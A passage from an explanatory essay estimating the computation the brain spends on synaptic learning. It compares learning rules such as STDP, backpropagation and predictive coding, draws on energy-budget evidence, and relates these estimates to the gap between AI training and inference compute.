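A number of this size has some outside support. Carlsmith notes that the biologist Upinder Bhalla put chemical computation at about a million "computations per second" in each neuron. With 1,000 synapses per neuron, that is 1,000 per synapse per second, the same as Dalrymple's figure. However, his estimate counts chemical events, and many of them may only keep the cell alive or hold a synapse's weight steady.

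Benna and Fusi's model, a chain of about as many variables as Dalrymple proposes, provides evidence on the other side. It stores memories very efficiently with purely linear interactions. But their test uses random, ready-made memories, so it shows only that storing a change doesn't require nonlinear chemistry. A synapse might still need such chemistry to determine which changes to make.

The guess of 1 FLOP per synapse per second has to cover everything, but at one spike per second, STDP alone takes 8 FLOPs per second. The guess works only if synapses carry closer to 0.1 spikes per second, or if a program can skip most of the updates. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, Dalrymple's 1,000 FLOPs per second equal 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs per spike, which is 10 to 100 times the top of Carlsmith's range for learning.

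## What would learning cost if the brain used something like backpropagation?

The learning rules counted so far use what happens at the synapse, sometimes combined with a general signal such as dopamine. They don't include a calculation of how the synapse affected a result several steps away. Suppose a tennis player hits a serve into the net. Millions of synapses between her eyes and her arm helped produce that serve, and a better serve would need some of them to be stronger and others weaker. A drop in dopamine would reach all of them alike. Researchers call working out each synapse's contribution "credit assignment."

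The standard solution in machine learning is backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error. This quantity is the weight's gradient. Gradient descent then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does anything similar, but the arithmetic operations in backpropagation are easy to count.

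### Six operations per weight

Take a network with three inputs, four hidden units and two outputs. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so there are 12 weights in the first layer of connections and 8 in the second. To learn from one example, a program goes through three stages:

1. It runs the network forward. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights and adds up the results, which takes 2 FLOPs per weight, or 40 in total.
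2. It compares the outputs with the correct answers and passes the errors back. A hidden unit's error is the sum of the output errors, each multiplied by the weight that connects the two units. This takes 2 FLOPs for each of the 8 weights in the second layer, or 16.
3. It changes the weights. For each one, it multiplies the receiving unit's error by the sending unit's activity and subtracts a small fraction of the result from the weight. This takes another 2 FLOPs per weight, or 40.

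For example, if the sending unit's activity is 0.5, the receiving unit's error is 0.2 and the fraction is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.01. The program can multiply each unit's error by the fraction once, before updating the weights. This adds almost nothing to the count, and neither does other work done once per unit, because each unit in a large network has many weights.

The small network needs 96 FLOPs to learn from an example and 40 to run, for a learning factor of 2.4. The factor is below 3 because the program doesn't have to pass errors back to the inputs. Skipping that step makes little difference in a network with many layers, so the total approaches 6 FLOPs per weight and the factor approaches 3. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) uses the factor of 3 to estimate the computation for training an image-recognition network.

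The factor also depends on how often the weights change. Machine learning programs usually average the gradients from a batch of examples before changing any weights. In deep networks with large batches, the backward pass (stages 2 and 3) almost always takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The ratio can range from 1 to 3, according to *What's the backward-forward FLOP ratio for neural networks?*, and small batches raise it because the computation for each weight update is spread over fewer examples.

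A brain that learns from each experience as it happens has, in effect, a batch size of one. This makes no difference to the simple rule above, but it matters for more elaborate ones. Adam, a popular method for choosing how far to move each weight, needs about 12 FLOPs per weight each time the weights change. Spread over a batch of 128 examples, that is about 0.1 FLOPs per weight for each example, but with a batch of one it is the full 12, which would raise the learning factor from 3 to 8.5.

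### Why experts say 2

Three of the experts Carlsmith consulted favoured a factor of about 2 or based their estimates on backpropagation. Konrad Kording gave the simplest argument, telling Open Philanthropy that running a computation backward takes roughly as much work as running it forward. Carlsmith gives the same reason for estimating that gradient descent takes about twice the computation of a static network.

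The forward pass takes 2 FLOPs per weight, and passing the errors back takes another 2. Counting only those two stages gives a total of 4, or twice the forward pass. Turning the errors into weight changes takes 2 more, which brings the total to 6, or three times the forward pass. Three is therefore the better factor for ordinary backpropagation, though the difference between 2 and 3 hardly matters in an estimate that spans a factor of 10,000.

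Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist, also gave 2 as his best guess in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019*. He accepted that the figure could be higher or lower, but said "this is a number we actually understand", because it comes from algorithms that work in large systems and that people have tried hard to optimise. This is good evidence about how much computation a capable learning method needs, but weaker evidence about the brain, which may learn in some other way.

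Pearlmutter also mentioned a worst case of 6 times the original program's computation, from work on automatic differentiation, in which software adds the operations a program needs to calculate gradients. This 6 is unrelated to the 6 FLOPs per weight. The multiple depends on the program. If a program multiplies two numbers, the backward pass has to calculate an error for each of them and add it to a running total, so one operation going forward needs four going back, for a factor of 5. In a neural network, every multiplication comes with an addition that needs no extra work in the backward pass, so two operations going forward need four going back, for a factor of 3.

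Pearlmutter thought 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse, doubled for learning, sounded fairly reasonable overall. The doubling adds 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse for learning, which is the top of Carlsmith's budget. Multiplying by 3 or 6 instead would raise the amount for learning to 200 or 500.

However, a more detailed signaling model may not require proportionally more computation for learning. Most of those 100 FLOPs might go toward modeling the shape of the voltage change after each spike. A learning rule could ignore that shape and use a cruder description of how the synapse affects its neuron. Learning would then still add only 4 FLOPs per weight, however detailed the signaling model is.

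### How often would the errors travel?

An artificial network uses every weight once for each example, so the natural comparison is between one forward pass and one backward pass. The brain estimate is instead based on spikes, with at least 1 FLOP for each. A backward pass takes more than 1 FLOP per synapse, because errors are graded numbers that the program has to multiply. If each synapse takes part in one backward pass for every spike it carries, learning adds 4 FLOPs to the 1 for signaling, so the learning factor is 5.

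That is less than the 8 FLOPs per spike for pair-based STDP. Backpropagation solves a much harder problem, but most of the difficulty lies in getting the right error to each neuron. Once a neuron has its error, the calculation at each synapse is as simple as a Hebbian rule.

The brain might not run one backward pass per spike, though. The table shows the computing power needed at other rates, assuming 1e14 synapses that each carry one spike per second.

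| Backward passes per second | Learning cost, in FLOP/s | Learning factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4e14 | 5 |
| 10 | 4e15 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 4e17 | about 4,000 |

In the same conversation, Kording also suggested that learning might account for most of the brain's computation if the brain has to update itself every second or every couple of milliseconds. He added that artificial systems might not need to update as often. A program could also skip many of the calculations in the table, since a weight's gradient is zero if the sending neuron has not fired.

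Adding a separate term for sending errors backward could also count that work twice. A brain that sent errors backward would need neurons and synapses to carry them, and the usual formula already counts every synapse and every spike. Only the weight changes would be left to add, at 2 FLOPs per spike. If signaling takes 1 FLOP per spike, the learning factor would then be 3. Artificial networks happen to have the same factor, but for a different reason.

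### Feedback alignment

Backpropagation passes errors back through the same weights that carried the signals forward. Synapses mostly work in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections whose weights matched the first. Feedback alignment removes the need for matching weights by sending the errors back through fixed random ones. The forward weights adjust until the random feedback becomes useful. If the errors still pass through every layer in turn, feedback alignment takes the same number of operations as backpropagation.

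Direct feedback alignment needs less computation than backpropagation because it sends the output errors straight to every hidden layer. Suppose each hidden layer has 1,000 units and the network has ten outputs. Backpropagation takes 2 million FLOPs to pass errors from one hidden layer to another, while direct feedback alignment takes only 20,000 to send the output errors to a hidden layer. This eliminates almost all the computation in the second stage and leaves a learning factor of about 2.

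*Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen–Pollack Feedback Alignment* (Casnici, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which the feedback weights are also learned. It needed fewer FLOPs than backpropagation whenever the hidden layers were larger than the output layer. It did about as well as backpropagation on simple images of digits and clothing, but with a seven-layer network and photographs from 100 categories, it got 37 percent right, compared with 65 percent for backpropagation. A low FLOP count per example is therefore a poor guide to the brain unless the method can also learn hard tasks.

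### Errors in the dendrites

In another proposal, each neuron handles signals and errors in different parts of its dendrites. Adam Marblestone, who expects the brain to use something like backpropagation, says in Open Philanthropy's notes that the same neuron has to take part in both the forward and backward pass. The error arrives in one part of the dendrites and has to change processes in another. He doesn't think this would take much computation.

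A rough count supports him. Giving each of 1e11 neurons one extra compartment for errors would add about 1.3e15 FLOP/s, if each compartment needs the 13 FLOPs per millisecond of Izhikevich's neuron model. This is a lot compared with 1 FLOP per spike, but it only doubles the computation needed for firing decisions. The synapses would also need to compare the error with their recent activity, but the Urbanczik–Senn rule, which makes a similar comparison, can run about as fast as ordinary STDP.

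Kording suggests that if plasticity depends on many factors spread across the cell, a single neuron might be equivalent to a three-layer network that trains itself by backpropagation. He thinks this would raise an estimate of 1e15 multiplications per second to 1e20. As with his view of ion channels, nearly all of the increase is in signaling, since backpropagation inside the neuron would only multiply the computation needed to run that network by about 3.

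### Predictive coding

Some biologically inspired methods need many rounds of calculation for each example. In predictive coding, each layer of the network predicts the activity of the next layer, and separate error units record the difference. Once the network receives the correct answer, units repeatedly adjust their activity to reduce these errors. The network changes its weights only after this activity settles. Each synapse can use information from its immediate neighbours, so nothing has to calculate the gradient for the whole network.

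Settling takes most of the computation. In each step, the program recalculates the predictions and passes the errors back by one layer, which takes 4 FLOPs per weight. Errors start at the output, so they need as many steps as there are layers to reach the first layer. With nine layers and nine steps, settling takes 36 FLOPs per weight. The first forward pass and the final weight changes add 2 each, for a total of 40 and a learning factor of 20. A program could skip the layers that the errors haven't reached yet, which would cut the computation for settling by nearly half.

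Casnici and colleagues tried to shorten this process by sending the output errors directly to every layer before settling begins. One settling step was then enough. They compared the methods on a nine-layer network that sorts small photographs into 200 categories. The table's operation counts follow from the steps of each method, and its times are for one pass through the 100,000 training images.

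| Method | FLOPs per weight | Learning factor | Seconds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 6 | 3 | 38 | 46% |
| Predictive coding with direct feedback | 10 | 5 | 54 | 35% |
| Standard predictive coding | 40 | 20 | 158 | 22% |
| Incremental predictive coding, which changes the weights after every settling step | 56 | 28 | 303 | 26% |

Standard predictive coding took about four times as long as backpropagation, and the incremental version took eight times as long. The true difference may be larger, because the timing test used only as many settling steps as there were layers, and these methods often need more. The run times increase somewhat less than the operation counts, but the order is the same.

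*Bio-Inspired Artificial Neural Networks based on Predictive Coding* (2025) measured the FLOPs for a complete weight update and also found that predictive coding consistently needed more than backpropagation. When compressing images, however, predictive coding performed about as well with half as many of the weights that generate the image. *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (2026) reports that starting the units closer to their final values makes predictive coding about as efficient as backpropagation. Much of the computation therefore seems to come from how programs implement the method, and learning this way probably doesn't require a factor of 20.

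The factor of 20 would be misleading for a brain estimate in any case. If real neurons settle in this way, they do it by firing, and an average firing rate already includes those spikes, so the estimate would only need to add the weight changes that follow. The brain may also have fewer layers than many artificial networks. Leadholm and colleagues point to evidence that much of the processing in the cortex passes through few stages.

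### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation also relies on settling, but the network settles even when it isn't learning. It receives an input and settles into a stable state, which gives its answer. To learn, the network nudges its output slightly towards the correct answer, settles again, and changes each weight according to the difference between the two states. *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model* (2026) notes that this requires no separate learned connections to carry errors back.

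The learning factor depends on the baseline. If each round of settling takes 20 steps, and each step takes as much computation as one forward pass through an ordinary network, learning takes at least 40 times as much computation as that forward pass. But running the settling network with fixed weights already takes 20 times as much, so learning only about doubles that network's computation, plus a little for the weight changes.

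Nudging can also improve predictive coding. Casnici and colleagues report results for a version that nudges the output in a similar way and takes about as long as standard predictive coding. On the photographs from 100 categories, a nine-layer network reached 59 percent accuracy with nudging and 40 percent without it, while backpropagation reached 66 percent. So at least one method with more biologically plausible weight updates comes fairly close to backpropagation's accuracy on a moderately hard task, although it takes several times as long to train.

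### Learning over time with e-prop

The methods so far assume a network that produces one answer to one input. But the brain's neurons also affect one another in loops, so a spike now may contribute to an error seconds later. Machine learning programs handle this with backpropagation through time, which stores the activity of every unit at every time step and then works through the record in reverse. For 1e11 neurons and one-millisecond steps, this requires storing at least 1e14 numbers per second of activity. The number of FLOPs per weight and time step stays about the same, but it is hard to see how a brain could replay its activity backward so precisely.

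E-prop, which Bellec and colleagues published in 2020, avoids the replay. Each synapse has an eligibility trace, and each neuron receives its own learning signal, an estimate of how its activity affects the error. The weight changes in proportion to the learning signal times the trace. This only approximates the true gradient because it leaves out some of a spike's later effects through other neurons.

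Updating every synapse each millisecond takes at least 2 FLOPs per synapse, or 2e17 FLOP/s for 1e14 synapses. In simple neuron models, a program that stores a running total for each receiving neuron can avoid most of this computation with a shortcut like the one for dopamine. Updating the totals takes about 4e14 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons, and using them takes roughly 5 FLOPs each time a spike passes through a synapse. If each synapse carries one spike per second, learning takes about 9e14 FLOP/s in total, close to the 8e14 for STDP.

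The learning signals could require more computation. If every neuron receives a different mixture of ten output errors, recalculating the mixtures each millisecond takes 2e15 FLOP/s. With 1,000 output errors, it takes 2e17 FLOP/s. A program could reduce this by updating the errors less often, or by sending each error only to the neurons that need it. Here too, the amount of computation depends mostly on the number of errors and how often they change, and very little on the arithmetic at each synapse.

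### Cheaper and more expensive methods

Node perturbation randomly raises or lowers the activity of neurons instead of calculating an error for each one. If the result improves, the synapses change to make those variations more likely. The program needs 2 FLOPs per weight to run the network and 2 to change the weights, so the learning factor is about 2. Carlsmith puts the factor below 2, but he also uses a factor of 2 for backpropagation instead of 3.

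The disadvantage is that all the variations affect the result together, so a single reward gives very little information about any particular neuron. A large network therefore needs many trials before the useful variations stand out from the rest. Blake Richards describes this as a trade between computation and time in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Blake Richards, September 20, 2019*. The learning factor stays low, but the total computation over all the trials can become very large.

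Besides the gradients that backpropagation calculates, second-order methods calculate how each weight's gradient would change if any other weight changed, which lets them take larger and better-chosen steps. With 1e14 weights, there are 1e28 pairs of weights, so doing this calculation for every pair once per second, at one FLOP each, would take 1e28 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to require even 1e21 FLOP/s.

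Richards says these methods are arguably much better than backpropagation, but that people don't use them because they need so much computation. When Marblestone spoke to Carlsmith in 2019 and 2020, he had not seen a proposal for how the brain could carry them out, and Paul Christiano thought it extremely implausible that the brain does so. These objections apply mainly to methods that consider every pair of weights. An approximation that stores one or two extra numbers per weight, as Adam does, needs no more computation than some of the synapse models that neuroscientists already use.

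### Evidence for and against gradients in the brain

Richards thinks the computation the brain needs for learning grows with network size in the same way as backpropagation's. People learn many tasks that evolution can't have prepared them for, from fewer examples than random perturbation would need. This is a good reason to doubt that the brain relies only on perturbation. But it doesn't show that the brain calculates gradients, and Marblestone, who is sympathetic to that idea, warns against assuming it.

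Leadholm and colleagues argue that attempts to make backpropagation biologically plausible conflict with several facts about neurons, and that the brain's established learning mechanisms are Hebbian. They also point out that networks trained by backpropagation tend to overwrite what they learned earlier, which people do much less. They have a stake in the argument because they are developing a rival AI system that uses Hebbian-like learning, but these difficulties are well known. Casnici and colleagues also note that early layers depend on errors from units they have no direct connection to, and can't change their weights until those errors arrive.

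The compute estimate depends little on whether the brain learns by a Hebbian rule or by something like backpropagation. STDP, a Hebbian rule, takes 8 FLOPs per spike. A rule resembling backpropagation takes about 4 with one backward pass per spike, or 2 if the estimate already counts the spikes that carry errors. All of these figures are consistent with Marblestone's expectation that both kinds of rule will stay within a factor of 10 to 100 of an estimate based on 1 FLOP per spike.

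Richards allows about 10 FLOPs per spike for learning, which is more than his preferred algorithm needs, since he says backpropagation adds only a small constant factor. The extra would cover more frequent updates or a more complicated synapse. He also mentions the post-synaptic density, a structure at the synapse whose molecules could in principle do many orders of magnitude more computation. But he cautions that these molecules may mainly keep a single weight stable, which a computer can do trivially even though it is difficult for a living cell.

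## What does the energy spent on learning suggest?

Every count so far has started from a particular learning rule, and nobody knows which rule the brain uses. The brain's energy use might offer a way around this. Suppose the brain spends the same amount of energy on each unit of computation, whether it is signaling or learning. The learning factor then follows from the two amounts of energy:

learning factor = 1 + energy spent on learning ÷ energy spent on signaling

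If signaling takes ten joules for every joule spent on learning, the factor is 1.1. Most estimates of this kind count molecules of ATP, which cells break down to release energy.

### A limit from the cortex's energy budget

Carlsmith applies this reasoning to Lennie's 2003 energy budget for the cortex, which is also a source for the low firing rates. In that budget, signaling uses more than half of the energy. Even if learning used all the rest, it would use less than signaling, so the factor would be below 2.

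Learning almost certainly uses much less than all of the energy left over from electrical signaling. Cells also use energy to replace fats and proteins and to maintain their internal scaffolding, whether or not the animal learns anything. Karbowski (2019), in *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory*, cites estimates that this upkeep may need about as much energy as signaling. Those estimates come from slices of brain tissue, which may behave differently from a living brain. If they are right, upkeep could account for nearly all of the leftover energy.

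The limit depends on how much energy signaling takes. Karbowski puts fast excitatory transmission, the signals that raise a receiving neuron's voltage, at 30 to 80 percent of the cortex's energy use. If signaling took only 30 percent, the limit would be a factor of 3.3, and at 80 percent it would be 1.25. Signaling also includes the energy used in firing, so its share should be higher than that of transmission alone.

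### Counting the molecules in a synapse

Karbowski estimated the energy plasticity uses directly. For a typical synapse in a rat's brain, he worked out how many molecules of each kind take part, how often each one acts, and how much ATP each action uses.

| Process | ATP per synapse per minute |
|---|---|
| Protein phosphorylation while the synapse is changing | 310,000 to 910,000 |
| Moving receptors around | 8,200 |
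| Rebuilding the synapse's internal scaffolding | 8,000 |
| Pumping out calcium | 6,000 |
| Making new proteins | 3,700 |
| Other processes | 4,500 |
| Total for plasticity | 340,000 to 940,000 |
| Fast excitatory transmission, for comparison | 8,400,000 |

Phosphorylation attaches a phosphate group to a protein, which can switch the protein on, and uses one ATP each time. The receiving side of a synapse contains about 10,000 proteins. Karbowski assumes that 10 percent of them become highly active during plasticity, and that each of these has one to three sites that gain a phosphate group 300 times a minute. In a resting synapse, phosphorylation uses only about 7,500 ATP per minute.

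In total, plasticity takes 4 to 11 percent as much energy as transmission, or 1 to 9 percent of all the energy the cortex uses. If energy use were proportional to computation, the learning factor would be 1.04 to 1.11.

The rate of 300 per minute is a middle value from measurements of a single protein, and the share of active proteins is also uncertain. If 30 percent were active instead of 10, plasticity would take 12 to 33 percent as much energy as transmission. In the most extreme case, with every site on every protein fully active, plasticity would take 15 million ATP per minute and the factor would be 2.8. The ratio could also differ in people. Karbowski's rat neurons fire four or five times per second, compared with Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 for humans. Lower firing rates would reduce both kinds of energy use, but not necessarily by the same proportion.

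Some later papers quote a higher figure. Pache and van Rossum (2023), in *Energetically efficient learning in neuronal networks*, credit Karbowski with an estimate of 3 million ATP per synapse per minute and say this is about 10 percent of the energy used by a rat's brain. In Karbowski's paper, the 3 million figure is for a hypothetical synapse in which every protein is highly active at one site. It equals 36 percent of the energy used for transmission, so it doesn't match the 10 percent either. The range of 340,000 to 940,000 is better to use.

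### Experiments on hungry flies

Whole animals seem to use far more energy to learn than these molecular counts suggest. In 2005, Mery and Kawecki trained fruit flies to associate an odour with a mechanical shock. They spaced the sessions out so that the flies formed long-term memories, then took away all food. The trained flies died about 20 percent sooner than the others, even after Mery and Kawecki controlled for the separate effects of the odour and the shock.

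*Energy efficient synaptic plasticity* (Li and van Rossum, 2020) describes two later studies that also suggest forming long-term memories takes a lot of energy. In 2013, Plaçais and Preat made starving flies form long-term memories, which shortened their lives by 30 percent. In 2017, Plaçais and colleagues found that flies doubled their sugar intake while forming such memories. Rapid training without breaks produces a less permanent memory that requires no new proteins and much less energy.

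Girard, Jiang and van Rossum (2023), in *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation*, converted these results into joules in two ways:

- The extra sugar contained about 42 millijoules, with a standard deviation of 160. After losses in digestion and metabolism, this would supply about 20 millijoules as ATP.
- Trained flies died about 4.5 hours sooner. A fly that isn't starving uses about 7 millionths of a watt, so 4.5 hours of life corresponds to about 110 millijoules, give or take 100.

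Girard and colleagues estimate that a fly spends roughly 100 millijoules on learning. They checked the second method on 1,000 simulated flies that each spent exactly 100 millijoules, and it gave 95 millijoules. They also guess that the memory holds about 10 bits, which makes 10 millijoules per bit, millions of times what a solid-state drive uses per bit.

Known processes at synapses use far less energy than this total. Using the figure of 3 million ATP per minute, Girard and colleagues calculate that one synapse would use 9 trillionths of a joule in an hour of plasticity. They write that even 1,000 synapses would fall short by a factor of 1,000, but their numbers give a factor of about ten million. More than ten billion synapses would have to change at once to use 100 millijoules in an hour, far more than a fly's brain has.

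The paper suggests that the brain may use the missing energy to replay the experience many times, which would be signaling. Training may also change how a fly moves or how its body works, in ways that the control experiments didn't fully remove. Teaching flies two associations instead of one could help identify where the energy goes. If this doubled the energy spent on learning, synapses would probably be the main consumers.

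The results from flies also conflict with the molecular counts on which kind of memory takes more energy. In flies, long-lasting memory takes more, but Karbowski (2021), in *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information*, roughly estimates that the later processes that make a change last need much less energy than the early ones. Either the flies use most of the energy for something other than changing synapses, or Karbowski's list leaves out something that uses a lot of energy.

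The fly results therefore can't be used to estimate a learning factor. Even if all 100 millijoules went to synapses, the calculation would also require the energy the fly's brain spent on signaling over the same period, but these experiments measured whole flies.

### Saving energy without saving computation

If a fly uses this much energy to learn one association, an animal that learned thousands would need some way to save energy. Li and van Rossum studied the problem in a simple model where the energy for changing a weight is proportional to the size of the change, up or down. If a weight rises by 5 and then falls by 4, it ends up only 1 higher, but the synapse has used enough energy for a change of 9.

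The energy wasted in learning grows quickly as a network stores more patterns, because learning each new pattern partly undoes the changes made for others. When a model neuron with 1,000 synapses learned to sort 1,900 random patterns, it used about 900 times the energy needed to move each weight straight to its final value.

Their solution, synaptic caching, gives each synapse a temporary part and a lasting part, which add up to its weight. New changes go into the temporary part, which takes little energy to change but may fade. When the temporary part at any synapse passes a threshold, the neuron makes the changes at all its synapses permanent. By then, many of the increases and decreases have cancelled out. If the temporary part uses no energy and never fades, a network learning to recognise handwritten digits needs 10 to 100 times less energy. Real synapses would save less, because waiting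 too long risks losing the memory and making changes permanent too often wastes energy.

Caching doesn't reduce the arithmetic the way it reduces energy use. A program must still calculate every weight change, and it must also update the temporary part and compare it with the threshold. Energy use could therefore fall by a factor of ten while the number of FLOPs rose.

*Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning* (van Rossum, 2023) describes another method with a similar effect. The network calculates a change for every synapse but makes only the largest ones. Pache and van Rossum report that restricting plasticity in this way could cut the energy spent on learning by a factor of 1,000 in a network as large as a monkey's primary visual cortex. The program would still have to calculate the changes it discarded.

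Skipping examples that a network already gets right saves both energy and computation. Pache and van Rossum describe a version of this method that used 2.2 times less energy on a standard set of digits and 8.4 times less on a similar set four times as large. It also sped up training on a computer by factors of 1.2 and 7.6. So the relationship between energy and computation depends on how the brain saves energy, if it does. All these energy savings also rest on the assumption that energy use depends on the number or size of weight changes, and Pache and van Rossum acknowledge that nobody has an accurate model of learning's energy use.

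### Does energy track computation?

For spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), energy use probably isn't proportional to computation. If STDP takes 8 FLOPs per spike and transmission takes 1, learning requires eight times as much computation as transmission, but Karbowski estimates that it uses only 4 to 11 percent as much energy. The two ratios would match only if transmission took about 70 to 200 FLOPs per spike.

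Someone who already accepts Carlsmith's high figure for transmission, which is 100, might see this as agreement, but transmission uses a lot of energy for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Sodium ions flow into the receiving neuron with each signal and the cell has to pump them out again, whereas a computer can just add a number to a voltage. Karbowski estimates that these ions are 100 to 1,000 times as numerous as the molecules involved in the faster processes of plasticity.

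The mismatch can also lead us to underestimate the computation learning requires, because a process that uses little energy may take a lot of computation to simulate. Each phosphorylation uses one ATP, so Karbowski's figures imply 5,000 to 15,000 phosphorylations per second at a synapse that is changing. If a program simulated each one at 10 FLOPs, 1e14 such synapses would need 5e18 to 1.5e19 FLOP/s. That is at least 50 times the top of Carlsmith's range for the whole brain, even though the process uses about a tenth as much energy as transmission. A simple learning rule might replace all of this chemistry with a few operations, but we can't tell from the energy figures whether it would.

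Some of the energy also goes to storing memories, whereas a computer needs no FLOPs to keep a number in memory. In Karbowski's model of a synapse, energy use rises during learning and returns to its normal level long before the memory fades. He interprets the normal level as the energy needed to keep all the older memories, and a new memory usually adds less than 10 percent to it.

Learning can also change how much energy signaling takes afterwards. Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton (2026), in *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity*, reanalysed five sets of recordings from synapses before and after their strength changed. Synapses respond slightly differently to each spike, and making them more consistent takes energy. From this variation, Malkin and colleagues inferred that most synapses had a larger energy budget after the change. They didn't measure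 energy directly, and their budgets have no physical units. But if they are right, some of the energy that plasticity requires would be counted as signaling in the brain's overall energy budget. A program simulating a synapse would need no extra arithmetic to make it more consistent.

For these reasons, the energy evidence deserves little weight in choosing a learning factor. It makes it unlikely that the brain spends most of its energy on changing synapses, but learning could still need most of the FLOPs. If someone has counted the operations in a plausible learning rule, the fact that the brain uses little energy to carry out the same process is not a good reason to lower the count.

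Physics links energy to computation more firmly, but it gives only an upper limit. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Carlsmith combines it with the brain's total energy use to put an upper limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, though he doesn't consider the method airtight. The same method can be applied to learning alone. At body temperature, the energy from one ATP molecule could erase at most about 29 bits, so Karbowski's 340,000 to 940,000 ATP per minute could erase at most about 160,000 to 450,000 bits per second at each synapse. If each FLOP erases 32 bits, the limit is about 5,000 to 14,000 FLOPs per synapse per second.

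Real synapses probably operate far below this ceiling, and a simulation might need more arithmetic than the process it copies. The ceiling is also well above Dalrymple's 1,000 FLOPs per synapse per second, so the energy available for plasticity doesn't rule out his figure or help to choose between it and the much lower count for STDP.

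## Does the choice match the gap between training and inference compute?

Brain estimates with and without learning don't correspond to training and inference compute in machine learning, because the difference between them is much smaller. ResNet-152, the image classifier that Carlsmith uses as an example, took about a billion times as much computation to train as it needs to label one picture. Adding pair-based STDP to a brain estimate that assumes fixed synapses multiplies it by about 9 if both neurons fire at the same rate, and by less if signaling takes more than 1 FLOP per spike.

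### Where the billion comes from

Training a model takes more computation than using it once because each training example takes more work, there are many examples, and developers often train other models before the one they keep.

Suppose a network has N weights and learns from D examples, counting an example again each time the program repeats it. By the earlier count for backpropagation, using the network once takes about 2N FLOPs and learning from one example takes about 6N. This gives:

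one use = 2N

one training run = 6ND

ratio = 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

If all the developers' runs together took R times as much computation as the final one, the ratio is 3DR.

The formula works well for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. According to *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), GPT-3 has 1.75e11 weights and took 3.14e23 FLOP to train. It learned from 3e11 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the formula gives 6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11 = 3.15e23 FLOP.

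For ResNet-152, dividing the training-to-inference ratio of 1e9 by 3 gives about 330 million pictures, counting repeats. If learning from a picture had taken no more computation than labeling it, training would still have taken 330 million times as much computation as one use, so nearly all of the gap comes from the number of examples.

The gap between training and inference compute can change enormously while the compute per example stays the same. Leadholm and colleagues compared their own system with a vision transformer, another kind of image-recognition network. The transformer had already gone through 14 million general pictures 90 times. They then trained it on 1,078 pictures of household objects, going through the set 25 times.

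| Training | Examples, counting repeats | Work per example, relative to one use | Total, relative to one use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, household objects | 27,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| ResNet-152 | about 3.3e8 | 3 | 1e9 |
| Vision transformer, general pictures | 1.3e9 | 3 | 3.8e9 |
| GPT-3 | 3e11 | 3 | 9e11 |

The ratio also depends on what counts as one use. For GPT-3, the table counts each token as one use. If one use is a 1,000-token answer, the ratio drops to 9e8. After GPT-3 has processed 9e11 tokens, its total inference compute equals its training compute.

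These figures cover only the final training run. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. A summary of that work, *Draft report on AI timelines*, assumes that a project's total cost is five times the cost of its final run. Some of that money may pay for things other than computation. If the same ratio held for computation, R would be 5 and GPT-3's ratio would rise to 4.5e12.

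### The same parts in a brain

In a brain, the extra work per example corresponds to the learning factor, and the number of examples to how long the brain has been learning. The developers' other runs have no obvious counterpart, but the main candidate is evolution, which selected among an enormous number of earlier brains.

The choice to count synaptic learning in a FLOP/s estimate determines only whether the estimate includes the learning factor. The time spent learning affects the total FLOP but not the FLOP/s.

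Cotra calculates such a total for one person. She multiplies 1e15 FLOP/s by 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years, which she takes as the time a person needs to reach peak productivity:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

Carlsmith means his 1e15 figure to cover the ability to learn new tasks, so the total of 1e24 already includes learning, and multiplying it by 3 would count learning twice. If the 1e15 instead covers only signaling, the total is 3e24 with a learning factor of 3, as in backpropagation, or 9e24 with a factor of 9.

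The choice matters little compared with the other uncertainties. Carlsmith's full range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s gives lifetime totals from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP. Someone who thinks ten years of learning are enough would divide these totals by about three, which would cancel out a learning factor of 3.

Training GPT-3 took 3e23 FLOP, which is close to the lifetime total. GPT-3 used about 1e12 FLOP to learn from each token, a thousandth of what the brain estimate allows for one second, but it made up most of the difference by training on 300 times as many tokens as there are seconds in 32 years.

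### Is the brain's training a lifetime or evolution?

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, points out that there is no obvious single way to measure how much computation "trained" the human brain. The two main answers are about 1e24 FLOP if we count one lifetime and about 1e41 FLOP if we count all of evolution.

Cotra gets the larger figure by assuming that about 1e21 animals were alive at any time, that a typical one was no more complex than a nematode (a tiny worm), and that its nervous system performed about 1e4 FLOP/s. Over the 1e16 seconds since the first neurons appeared, that adds up to 1e41 FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* instead derives upper bounds of 2e40 and 6e40 FLOP from energy use. The smaller bound is still 2e16 times the lifetime total, although evolution's true total could be below it.

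Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a lifetime is the better comparison. He compares the genome to the code that programmers write and a person's learning to the training run that follows. The genome's size supports this view. It contains about 7.5e8 bytes, or 6e9 bits, which is one bit for every 17,000 synapses if the brain has 1e14. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* compares the genome's size with the number of synapses to argue that evolution can't plausibly have tuned each synapse separately. People also learn to drive and read, skills too recent to have evolved.

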